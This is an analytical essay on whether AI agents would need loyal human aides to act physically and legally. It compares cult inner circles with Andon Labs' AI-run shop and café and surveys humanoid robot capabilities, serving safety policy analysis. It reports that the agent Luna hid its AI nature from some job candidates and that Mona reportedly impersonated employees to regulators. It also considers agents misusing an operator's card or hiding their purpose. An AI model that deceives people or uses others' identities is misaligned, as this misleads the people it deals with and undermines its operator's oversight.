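# Whether AI agents would still need human lieutenants to act in the world

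## What lieutenants do for a leader

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email, a phone line or a payment card. Agents write software, answer customers and place orders, but they have no body, legal name or standing of their own with a bank or a court. Some people who talk to AI models every day have become devoted to them, and a few have acted in the world on a chatbot's behalf. Charismatic human leaders have long relied on a few devoted aides to carry out their wishes. Would an AI with a goal outside the computer need such people too?

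Whether AI agents need human lieutenants matters for safety policy. A company that runs a chatbot can see which users spend the most time with it and could check them for dependence, meaning reliance that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other people or the user's own judgement. That check might catch much of what an AI does in the world if it can act only through devoted people, but would miss most of it if the AI can get the same things done with a company credit card and a courier.

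Here, the operator is the person or company that runs an agent and supplies its accounts, money and legal cover. A paid stranger is someone hired for a single task, who need not know the task's purpose or who is behind it. A lieutenant knowingly and repeatedly acts for a leader, or for an AI, out of loyalty and not only for pay. A paid stranger and a lieutenant may do the same task, such as delivering a parcel, and much of what follows depends on when it matters which of them does it.

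### Three inner circles

Rajneeshpuram was the commune that followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh built in central Oregon in the early 1980s. His top assistant, Ma Anand Sheela, ran it. According to the Oregon History Project, Sheela bought the 64,000-acre ranch in July 1981, and the following April she told about 60 followers to move to the nearby village of Antelope so the group could take control of its city council. In 1984 she tried to take control of Wasco County too. A programme called Share-A-Home recruited homeless people from around the country who were eligible to vote, to help win two seats on the county commission. That September, her circle contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in the town of The Dalles with salmonella, poisoning 751 people. They did this to reduce the number of other residents able to vote, according to Oxford University Press's blog (2009).

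By the same account, probably no more than a dozen leaders knew fully of the poisonings or took part in them, and prosecutors eventually indicted seven members over various murder and conspiracy plots. That dozen is hard to compare with the commune's total population, because Share-A-Home was bringing in newcomers at the time, but it is only a fifth of the party that moved to Antelope. Much of the detail comes from the commune's former mayor and a laboratory assistant, who both talked to the authorities in 1985. The University of Oregon's *Apocalypse Here* traces the standard account to these two insiders. In that account, Sheela directed the plot with Ma Anand Puja, a nurse who ran the commune's medical corporation.

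How much Rajneesh himself ordered is still in dispute. According to Food Safety News, Sheela was his only contact with the outside world during a long period of isolation. He later accused her of using that time to create "a fascist state", and he invited state and federal officials to investigate. He might well have made the same accusation if he had known everything, so it is weak evidence that he didn't. Prosecutors never charged him over the salmonella, though he pleaded guilty to immigration offences.

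Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, was larger and far richer. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by then, and finds that roughly a dozen of the inner circle, or about one member in 800, personally carried out the assassinations and attacks. Ordinary members helped, often without knowing it, for example by staffing the production sites. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, estimated that the sect had assets of more than $1 billion and 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, which would make the dozen an even smaller fraction. The inner circle is bigger if counted more loosely. The founder, Shoko Asahara, ran for parliament in 1990 alongside 24 members of his inner circle, and the staff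 report's list of members by role includes a lawyer, the heads of the sect's so-called ministries and a manager of affiliated companies.

There is less doubt about who gave the orders in Aum Shinrikyo than in Oregon. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2022) gives the official Japanese position that the sect carried out its attacks under Asahara's direction. Days after the subway attack, Asahara denied any part in it in a video message. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of a study based on interviews with key members, some of them on death row, writes that Asahara ordered a killing as early as 1989.

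The best record of how lieutenants handle money comes from Peoples Temple, the American church whose members died in a mass murder and suicide at Jonestown, Guyana, in November 1978. *Closing the Books* (Moore 1985) follows the hunt for the church's assets. Moore is not neutral, because her sister Carolyn Layton was one of the aides involved, but the chapter draws heavily on depositions taken by a court-appointed receiver who was looking for the money. By the end of 1978, investigators had located about $8.5 million, more than $7 million of it in two Panamanian banks. Six people controlled most of the foreign finances. That is about one for every 150 of Jonestown's roughly 900 residents, and a smaller share if members in California are counted.

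Jim Jones, the leader of Peoples Temple, set the general financial policy, and his aides worked out the details. He often said to spread the money so that no one person or bank knew about all of it, according to the Jonestown Institute's *Expenditures by Peoples Temple in Guyana*. When Terri Buford, a financial secretary, needed a name for a new front organisation in Panama, the church's lawyer there suggested naming it after a saint, and she chose Saint Peter.

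The figures of a dozen, a dozen and six don't establish a pattern, because they count different things. The first counts people who knew of a crime or joined in, the second counts people who personally committed crimes, and the third counts people who could move money. The sample is also skewed, because all three groups are well documented as a result of criminal investigations. A leader who managed quietly with no inner circle, or with a very large one, would not turn up in such records.

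The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that directing a considerable number of people normally, though not always, takes a staff, a definite group the leader can rely on to carry out policy and specific commands. Custom, affection, ideals or material interest may tie the staff to the leader. Weber thought that material interest alone made for a relatively unstable tie, and that the staff must normally also believe the leader's authority is legitimate.

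In Weber's scheme, a charismatic leader's staff are disciples chosen by the leader for their personal qualities. They have no salary, career, fixed area of responsibility or rulebook, and they tend to live together on gifts.

Weber's argument applies only partly to AI, because it concerns ruling people. An agent that rents a server or orders stock isn't ruling anyone, so by his argument it needs no staff for that. His remark about material interest may be more useful. It suggests that people who serve only for pay are adequate for an errand but may fail when a long or dangerous undertaking comes under strain.

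### What the aides supplied

Apart from theology, the aides in these cases supplied four things. The most obvious was physical access, the ability to be in a place and handle what is there. Somebody had to walk into the restaurants in The Dalles. On Jonestown's last day, three members left on foot with cash and gold and hid part of it in the jungle.

Second, lieutenants provide legal identity. Only a legal person, meaning a human or a recognised organisation, can legally own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, for example, one of Asahara's ministers in Aum offered cash for a remote sheep station in Western Australia in April 1993, and the owner refused. The sect then formed two companies, named Asahara and a member with Australian citizenship as directors of each, and in June bought the station through one of them for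 about $400,000. At the sect's New York office, the bills, ledgers, accounts and tax records were all in the name of the nun who managed it.

Someone also has to earn, hold and move money. The Temple's aides set up dummy corporations and signed for the accounts, and after a defection in 1977 Buford moved about $1.5 million from Panama to Zurich.

The fourth, institutional trust, is the willingness of a bank, a ministry or a supplier to deal with someone. Aum's dealings show how it differs from legal identity. In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised the sect as a religious corporation, which brought large tax breaks and, in practice, freedom from most official scrutiny. Its net worth rose from about $4.3 million to more than $1 billion in six years. Senate investigators heard repeatedly that recognition had been a turning point, though a fast-growing sect would presumably have got richer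 anyway. Aum also had a properly incorporated company in the United States, but this didn't secure suppliers' trust. When it tried to buy a laser measuring system from the Connecticut firm Zygo, the firm became suspicious and contacted the export licensing authorities, and the sale fell through.

A single errand often required all four. In August 1976 three young women from the Temple went to Panama City to become signatories on its accounts. One of them, Debbie Blakey, later told the receiver that the head of the bank had been a little nervous because she did not know the name of the account. He looked at their passports, and the women signed papers in Spanish. Looking at the passports was an identity check, which a bank, registry or platform uses to tie an account to a real, named human. The women had to appear in person, pass that check, take signing power over the money and reassure the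 banker enough that he would go ahead.

A hired clerk could have done most of that, but loyal aides also kept secrets. When Aum asked a mine near its Australian station for earthmoving equipment, the mine would lend it only with a mine worker at the controls, so the sect hired a digger without an operator from a rental company. Loyal aides also persisted. Two members lived on the station from October 1993 to April 1994, taking instructions from Japan by fax and telephone, and the New York manager was still a devotee of Asahara when Senate staff interviewed her after the subway attack.

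Lieutenants used their own judgement on matters their orders didn't cover, as Buford did with the names and numbers of accounts. Layton went further and, by Buford's account, kept a single sheet listing every account and safe deposit box, and no one else had all the information. Lieutenants also accepted risk. When Australian customs officers found dangerous chemicals in the luggage of Asahara's party, two senior members pleaded guilty, told the authorities the acid was for gold mining, and were fined about $1,750 each.

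Lieutenants could also turn disloyal, and the Temple had to rearrange its finances each time. Moore observes that hiding wealth under individuals' names worked only while those individuals stayed loyal. When Tim Stoen, the legal adviser who had set up the first Panama accounts, left in 1977, the group had to change them all. Members had signed hundreds of blank sheets of paper, and the leaders assumed he had taken some. Blakey's defection in May 1978 forced the group to make changes again. It then put its main account, which held over $5 million, under the name of Esther Mueller, an elderly resident of Jonestown whose main advantage was that she seemed unlikely to leave. Buford had signing power as well as knowledge of the accounts, and the group moved the money again when she fled that autumn.

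Some of the apparent loyalty in these groups came from people having no safe way to leave. In Aum, fear and shared guilt helped keep members of the inner circle in the sect. Bleek points out that early crimes made it hard for them to contemplate leaving because they were already implicated, and in 1989 the sect killed a disillusioned member who tried to go.

### A test for each task

Tasks that an AI might want done in the world fall into four groups, ordered by the least commitment they require from a human. The AI may be able to do a task alone, do it on its operator's authority (using the operator's accounts, money and legal name), or pay a stranger to do it. Otherwise, the task needs a dedicated person, a lieutenant. Only a task in this last group is evidence that an AI needs lieutenants, which is a much stronger claim than that a devoted user would make things easier.

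An operator who keeps serving an agent's goals out of loyalty, when the operator no longer shares them, has become a lieutenant. An agent that uses an operator's card for something the operator has forbidden has no authority to do so, and this misuse counts as the agent acting alone.

We can apply the test to Aum's sheep station by putting the sect's leaders in the place of the AI. The sect engaged outsiders for surprisingly ordinary work. A Perth estate agent showed them properties, a consulting geologist advised on the land, and a travel agent arranged vehicles and a chartered aircraft. After customs seized the party's chemicals, the estate agent and the geologist obtained replacements. When the state's Pastoral Board threatened to revoke the lease unless an Australian managed the property, the sect hired a manager, who says he saw no experiments. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations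 does not suggest that any of these outsiders knew the sect was testing sarin on sheep there.

Members did the laboratory work. They also tried to keep outsiders away from the flock, insisting that if the sheep had to be shorn at all, the shearers come from Japan. A local shearer could have done this routine job, but he might have seen what the group was doing. This suggests that the group needed devoted people more for secrecy than for difficult tasks. An AI with a lawful and presentable purpose might therefore accomplish a lot through strangers, and one with something to hide much less.

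### Where the comparison is weak

A human leader already has a body and a legal name. Asahara was a director of his own companies, and nothing obvious stopped Jones from opening a bank account himself. Such leaders used aides to extend their reach, for convenience, and sometimes to distance themselves from a crime. The three groups therefore show how lieutenants help a leader, but they are much weaker evidence of what a leader could not have done without them.

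One episode comes closer to the position of an AI without a robot, which can send instructions but cannot go anywhere itself. In October 1993 Asahara applied to return to Australia, but the immigration department refused him a visa. Two other members got visas and spent about the next six months at the station with the fax machine.

The comparison also fails because an AI would not need everything that aides did. Buford said Layton kept her master sheet partly because Jones could not remember numbers. Software can keep a ledger, and an agent can run in several copies at once, so an AI would not need a person for the clerical part of a lieutenant's work. An AI agent also ordinarily has an operator who supplies accounts, money and legal cover. None of the three groups had a real counterpart to the operator, since nobody above Jones or Asahara routinely supplied these things.

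## Two businesses run by an AI, and what people did for them

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup in San Francisco, opened a shop and a café in 2026 and put an AI agent in charge of each. Unlike Jones or Asahara, both agents had an operator, and their workers were ordinary employees. The two businesses therefore show fairly clearly which tasks people still have to do when an agent has money, accounts and legal cover.

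The shop, Andon Market, opened on Union Street in San Francisco on 1 April. Its agent, Luna, has run on several of Anthropic's Claude models. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Luna's task was to set up a profitable shop. It chose the stock, advertised jobs on Indeed and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, adds that it had security cameras, email and a phone line. An Andon Labs employee, Leah Stamm, was its main human contact. A separate monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule.

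Andon Café opened in Stockholm in mid-April with a budget of just over $21,000. Its agent, Mona, initially ran on Google's Gemini. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, an Associated Press story, reports that Mona was told only to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona then arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas made the coffee, and Mona sent them instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service, often outside working hours.

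### Nine tasks

The table below splits the running of the two businesses into nine tasks. Some entries in the last column are inferences. An agent can't be a party to a contract, so where no report names the party, it was probably the operator's company.

| Task | Who decided | Who acted | Whose legal name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | Andon Labs | Andon Labs signed, then handed over the premises | Andon Labs or a company it owns |
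| Permits | Mona in Stockholm; Luna with Andon Labs' help in San Francisco | Mona filed the police application; a person must approve any that need BankID | Operator's company |
| Payroll | Luna set pay rates; Andon Labs guaranteed the pay | Andon Labs, as employer | Andon Labs (shop) |
| Hiring | The agents | The agents advertised and interviewed | Andon Labs (shop) |
| Suppliers | The agents | The agents ordered; staff dealt with what arrived | Operator's company |
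| Prices | The agents | The agents | None needed |
| Opening the door | Luna set the shop's hours | Employees | None needed |
| Serving | The agents set the terms; staff handled each customer | Employees | None needed for the act itself |
| Dismissal | Luna recommended it after prompting; Andon Labs approved it | People at Andon Labs | Andon Labs |

Neither agent's name appears in the last column. The shop is a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, a company Andon Labs owns outright. Andon Labs signed the lease for the Stockholm café and then gave the space to Mona, according to lukaspetersson's *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*.

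The lease is the clearest case of an operator doing something the agent could not have done with its own resources. Three years at $7,500 a month comes to $270,000, nearly three times Luna's entire $100,000 budget, so the budget can't have been what persuaded the landlord to sign. Andon Labs took on the lease, the riskiest commitment, before Luna made any decisions about the shop, so "run by an AI" describes only what happened afterward.

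Fortune (2026) reports that the café's agent posted the job listings, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers, all without a person. *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, daily.dev's summary of Andon Labs' own launch post, says that the store's agent, Luna, chose not to tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. But in at least one call, when an applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face.

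Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. SUCCESS reports that Luna set pay $2 an hour lower for the women it hired than for the man. With so few hires, the gap could have a cause other than sex, such as experience. A worker who wanted to challenge it would have to bring the complaint against Andon Labs, as the employer.

### BankID and the police permit

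Much of Swedish bureaucracy relies on BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individual people for logging in to public services and signing documents. An agent can't hold a BankID, so when an application requires one, the agent can do all of the paperwork, but an employee or a founder has to approve the filing on their own phone. Approval takes moments but ties the filing to that person.

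Mona applied for the café's outdoor seating permit through an online police service that did not require BankID, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Mona attached a sketch of the seating that it had generated without seeing the street outside. The police sent the sketch back for revision, but Mona eventually got the permit.

An official body dealt with an AI agent from start to finish because its online service did not require BankID. Andon Labs remarked on this, which suggests that the requirement had got in the way elsewhere. Whether an agent needs a human to get a permit may depend more on the online service's identity check than on the permit's importance. That could change in either direction, since offices can add or drop identity checks.

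PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* says that Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. The report is brief and secondhand, and this analysis does not rely on it. If it is accurate and the employees had not agreed, Mona was acting alone under the test in the previous section, because an operator's authority does not cover using other people's names. Mona would also have used the employees' identities without having won any loyalty from them.

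### Correcting the boss

The café's baristas spent a lot of effort dealing with Mona's mistakes. In the first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches that called for fresh. The staff put the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a shelf where customers could see them.

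One of the baristas told the news agency AFP that ordering was not Mona's strong point and complained that he could not use the surplus for anything on the menu (The Express Tribune, 2026).

None of these corrections took special skill. The baristas knew there was no stove because they were standing in the kitchen. Mona could have learned the same thing from an inventory of the equipment, and a photograph of the street would have improved the police sketch. Some of what looks like human judgement in these stories is information that a person on the premises has and the agent lacks.

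The San Francisco staff complained instead that Luna hardly managed them. One told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop was not making money. Felix Carson, another employee, was gloomier about having an AI boss. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* quotes him telling TIME, "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work." Neither man sounds like a follower, but they did the job, which was enough to keep the shop open.

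### The dismissal

In August, Andon Labs announced what it believed to be the first case of an AI boss firing a human. Perrigo (2026) reported the story exclusively for TIME in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The logs that Andon Labs released show that the agent played a smaller part in the firing than that headline suggests.

Andon Labs asked whether the shop had basic rules for its staff. It had none, so Luna wrote a handbook. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, which follows the logs closely, the handbook allowed a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. Repeated lateness after a warning could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory.

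One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday while working alone. Luna excused each incident. When the employee promised to be in at 10:45 one morning, Luna replied that the first hour was always quiet and there was no need to rush, and the employee clocked in at 11:08.

Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning, because no earlier formal step was on file. A staff member then told Luna that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026) quotes the staff member's next message, which mentioned something going wrong on every shift and asked Luna to consider "if this is really the right fit". Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, admitted to TIME that this was a leading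 question. Luna recommended parting ways only after this message, and advised that someone do it in a conversation. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Accounts differ on whether Luna warned the worker before the firing. Stan writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings for months, and Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, also mentions repeated warnings. Luna's own message about the empty file suggests otherwise, and it deserves more weight because it was written at the time.

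It is hard to call this fully Luna's decision. People supplied the reminder about the rules, the history of earlier conversations and a broad hint about the answer. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with seven leading models and reported that most would have done the same. If the replay included that hint, it mainly measured how readily models follow one. Petersson was more modest than the announcement, saying that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

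An incident from around the same time shows a limit unrelated to judgement. The same employee messaged during a shift to say they were heading out, with nobody else working. Luna told them to turn around and offered to handle whatever they needed remotely. Its front-door camera then showed the shop empty, with the door open and the sign lit. Luna could see and record this, but it could not staff the counter itself.

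### Neither business pays its way

TIME reported that Andon Market's bank balance had fallen from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, a drop of $38,814.

That is not quite a trading loss either, because some of the money went on setting up the shop, and Andon Labs may have paid some costs from other funds. Five months' rent alone would be $37,500, which is almost the whole fall. If the rent came out of Luna's account, sales must have covered nearly all of the wages, stock and fitting out, which seems unlikely for a shop that employees and visitors describe as quiet. It seems more likely that Andon Labs paid part of the cost. The news site SFGate visited in September and found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

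The café started better, taking in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, or a little over 3,000 kronor a day, according to PYMNTS. In May, the Associated Press reported that sales had passed $5,700 but less than $5,000 of the original budget remained, with much of the rest spent on one-off setup costs. On 12 November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had still not made a profit and had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

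The decline looks like novelty wearing off. Thirteen days after the San Francisco shop opened, a post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, acknowledged that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI and that this would not sustain a three-year lease. For now, both agents depend on their operator for money as well as a legal name.

### Two complaints about the experiments

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls Andon Market a store with no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup behind it. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Petersson wants to make the public think about AI employers while people can still shape the outcome. These motives are compatible, and a stunt can still produce good records, but the marketing motive affects how to read them. Andon Labs wrote most of the underlying accounts and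 chose which anecdotes to publish. It also asked Luna the leading question and announced the result as a historic first. Its Y Combinator profile describes its aim as autonomous organisations without humans in the loop, so it has a reason to present its agents as independent. The admissions of prompting and failure go against that interest, which makes them more credible than the rest of the record.

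Willison objects to involving people who never agreed to take part. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. Police staff had to deal with a drawing of a street that Mona had never seen. Willison argues that the company should keep its own people in the loop for any outgoing action that affects others.

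This objection is fair, and it means the count of human helpers should include outsiders. Wholesalers' clerks and a police officer did checking work that Andon Labs didn't pay for, and none of them appear on its staff list. An agent that makes many small errors can look more independent than it is if outsiders fix them. Outsiders such as suppliers may put up with a few panicked emails from a new customer, but they would presumably tire of a year of them.

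Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked the Associated Press who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Staff have an answer to a version of that question, because Andon Labs backs their employment contracts. For customers, the question of blame is why an operator's name on a permit matters.

### Bodies, names and corrections

Opening the shop, restocking the shelves and making the coffee were physical tasks that the agents had no way to do in these premises. Ordinary paid workers did them without any particular belief in the project. Dismissing the employee was not a physical task, although a person handled the conversation. Luna had interviewed candidates by video and could have dismissed someone the same way. It recommended a human for reasons of tact, and Andon Labs, as the legal employer, had its own reasons for wanting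 control.

The legal contributions were fewer, but the whole arrangement depended on them. Andon Labs signed the leases, employed the shop's staff and owned the companies. An individual's BankID was also a legal contribution when an application required one. These acts took little time compared with a barista's working week, and most did not need to be repeated.

Corrections came from the widest range of people: baristas, Andon Labs staff, suppliers and the police. The age of the evidence matters most here, because better models should need fewer corrections of basic mistakes, such as forgetting that the café has no stove. Mona was running on Gemini when it opened the café, and Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal. But Luna was still lenient on a newer model. In July, running on Claude Fable 5, it logged "no issue" when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes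 late.

No task in either business required a lieutenant's commitment. The Andon Labs staff who regularly steered Luna came closest to being lieutenants, but they were working on their company's experiment, and Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. A devoted aide would have been less likely to step in.

These findings may not fully apply to other agents, because they come from two small sites with one operator, which wanted the agents to succeed and told everyone what it was doing. An agent with a hostile or absent operator, or one that had to hide its purpose from its staff, would face different obstacles. Without Andon Labs, Luna would have had no lease, employment contracts or card, and a more capable model would not by itself have provided them.

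## Physical access: robots, connected devices and ordinary services

Physical access involves several abilities, including finding out what is in a place, moving objects, getting someone admitted, and having equipment repaired or installed. An agent can have one of these without the others. Luna could see through a camera that its shop was empty, but it could not stand behind the counter.

Sensing is the easiest of these for an agent to do alone. Cameras, thermometers and electricity meters already send data over the internet, and an agent with the right login can read thousands of them at once. But they cover only what someone has chosen to monitor. Mona, for example, had no view of the street it sketched for the Stockholm police. An agent could fill most such gaps by paying someone nearby to take a photograph.

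Few connected devices can pick anything up, but an agent with a payment card can have a delivery firm carry almost any ordinary object across a continent to a reception desk or a loading bay. Moving it from there to a particular shelf upstairs usually takes somebody who belongs in the building.

An agent can often restart a machine, reinstall its software or cut its power remotely, but someone has to replace a burnt-out component on site. Most businesses use a maintenance contract for such repairs. The technician brings tools and experience, so the agent doesn't need to know how to do the job.

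Entering a building depends on somebody's consent. An agent can open an electronic lock if its operator controls the building's access system, and couriers and booked contractors can get past most front desks. In each case, an owner or tenant has agreed beforehand.

AI agents can reach a growing number of things directly. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology website, argues that they may soon be able to use any robot or internet-connected device much as they use digital tools now. It also concedes that language models are slow between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems.

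### A car factory and a simulated humanoid

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a trial of the model on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. It succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind describes as a pilot test.

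A 96% success rate means one failure in 25, which may be tolerable on a line where a worker can pick up a stray bracket. Failures add up over a longer job. If a repair took ten steps, each with an independent 96% chance of success, a robot that could not recover from mistakes would finish it only about two times in three. Robots can recover from some mistakes, and Apollo 2 corrected gaps in its trays without help. But DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be hard to eliminate, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*.

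Two weeks later, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published a broader test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The firm gave nine general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test covered ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

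The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, against 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's results varied widely by task. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal without disturbing packages. It got no laundry into the washing machine in 10 attempts. It succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts at the other five tasks, which were making a chess move, carrying a box to a shelf, loading a dishwasher, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants.

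All nine models passed every walking episode, but in 90 attempts at the dishwasher they got a total of five dishes into the rack. Grasping was a persistent problem. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that whenever the robot delivered a box to the shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between its palms, without closing its fingers. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile.

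These results are much more encouraging for an agent inspecting a building than for one changing something there, since a robot that can walk around with a camera is already useful for inspection.

### From a prepared line to an unfamiliar building

The Mercedes-Benz robot did one job with one family of parts, after some weeks of extra training. A robot entering an unfamiliar building would not have had comparable training for it. According to UA.News, Parada, who heads robotics at DeepMind, told reporters that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific scenarios and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. A robot's high score on one narrow job is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do a different one.

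Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists Google's results for the previous version of the model, using an Apollo robot for general handling tasks. The robot picked things up successfully 76.3% of the time from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. With a different pair of hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time, which suggests that robots may struggle to fit spare parts. DeepMind says the new version's success rate is 30% to 100% higher, depending on the task. If those are relative gains and they apply to picking things up from the floor, the new rate would be between 59% and 91%, which is still below the factory result.

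Buildings also differ in ways that developers don't anticipate. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* collects examples from robotics companies. In one, a Fauna Robotics robot that walked well on nearly every surface tripped on a rough, high-friction carpet, so the team bought a lot of carpets.

A simulator has a related weakness, because it contains only what its programmers put into it. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation that assumed workers would always walk to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this small mismatch greatly affected how well the company's algorithms performed. Simulators can also miss wear in the hardware. Some of Agility Robotics' older machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time. A simulation would not have shown this fault unless someone had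 thought to model the flexing.

The simulated humanoid also relied on a separate controller for balance, the hardest part of using legs. Anthropic found in its own tests that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. An agent that gained control of a robot without such a controller might barely be able to use it.

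AI agents sometimes do better with real hardware than these results suggest. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, people had it painting with a cheap robot arm and slicing cucumbers, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. It paused for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, and a Yale doctoral student called it "not very useful" for now. But some of that slowness was easy to remove. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With better control software and the same model, successes rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, and the average cost of AI processing fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt, which is still more than $4 a bottle.

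Observers disagree about how long the remaining problems will last. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) expects them to take many years, perhaps decades, to solve, noting that the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks a person could do in minutes. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* suggests that workable humanoids do not look far off. The Robocurve result supports the optimists' view of software, which can improve within weeks. It is less relevant to whether a machine can run for months where nobody knows how to repair it.

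### How many robots are at work

An agent can use only the robots it can get hold of, and counts of humanoids vary widely. The International Federation of Robotics found that about 7,000 were sold in 2025 for industrial and professional service use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. That figure excludes consumer and military models. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* reports that the research firm Interact Analysis counted more than 20,000 built that year, with only about 10% in real-world use. Most of the rest went to research, data collection and entertainment.

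The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder*. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) puts the total above 22,000. A Chinese industry committee claims more than 40,000 for China alone, which *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives as 97% of the world's shipments. These totals can't all be right unless they use different definitions of a humanoid. All three count shipments, so they don't show how many robots are doing practical work rather than dancing on a stage or standing in a laboratory.

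The number doing useful work is much smaller. Alex Zhou, founder of LinkerBot, put it in the low thousands in October, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), and that fits Interact Analysis's 10%. Nexithon also reviewed the filings of Agility Robotics, which listed on Nasdaq in November. The filings show that Agility had three robots at its flagship customer and took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026, with no robot sales. A related company has ordered 1,000 robots from Agility for $300 million, or $300,000 each, due to ship in 2027.

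Buying a humanoid robot in the United States may also be difficult because the country has banned imports of Chinese humanoids over data security, according to Hindustan Times. Chinese firms make most humanoids.

Older kinds of robot are far more common. Factories installed around 542,000 industrial robots in 2024. But most of these stand in one place and repeat one task, and Epoch AI notes that the large majority follow scripts or a remote human operator. An agent that took over a welding arm could only weld the parts that reached it or leave them unwelded.

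The shipment counts don't include the people who keep the machines running. Someone had to work out what was wrong with Agility's crouching robots, and teaching a robot a new skill can take a lot of human labour. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist says that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times before a model trained on the recordings can do it alone. An agent with a robot may need fewer people to carry things, but it will still need some to look after the robot.

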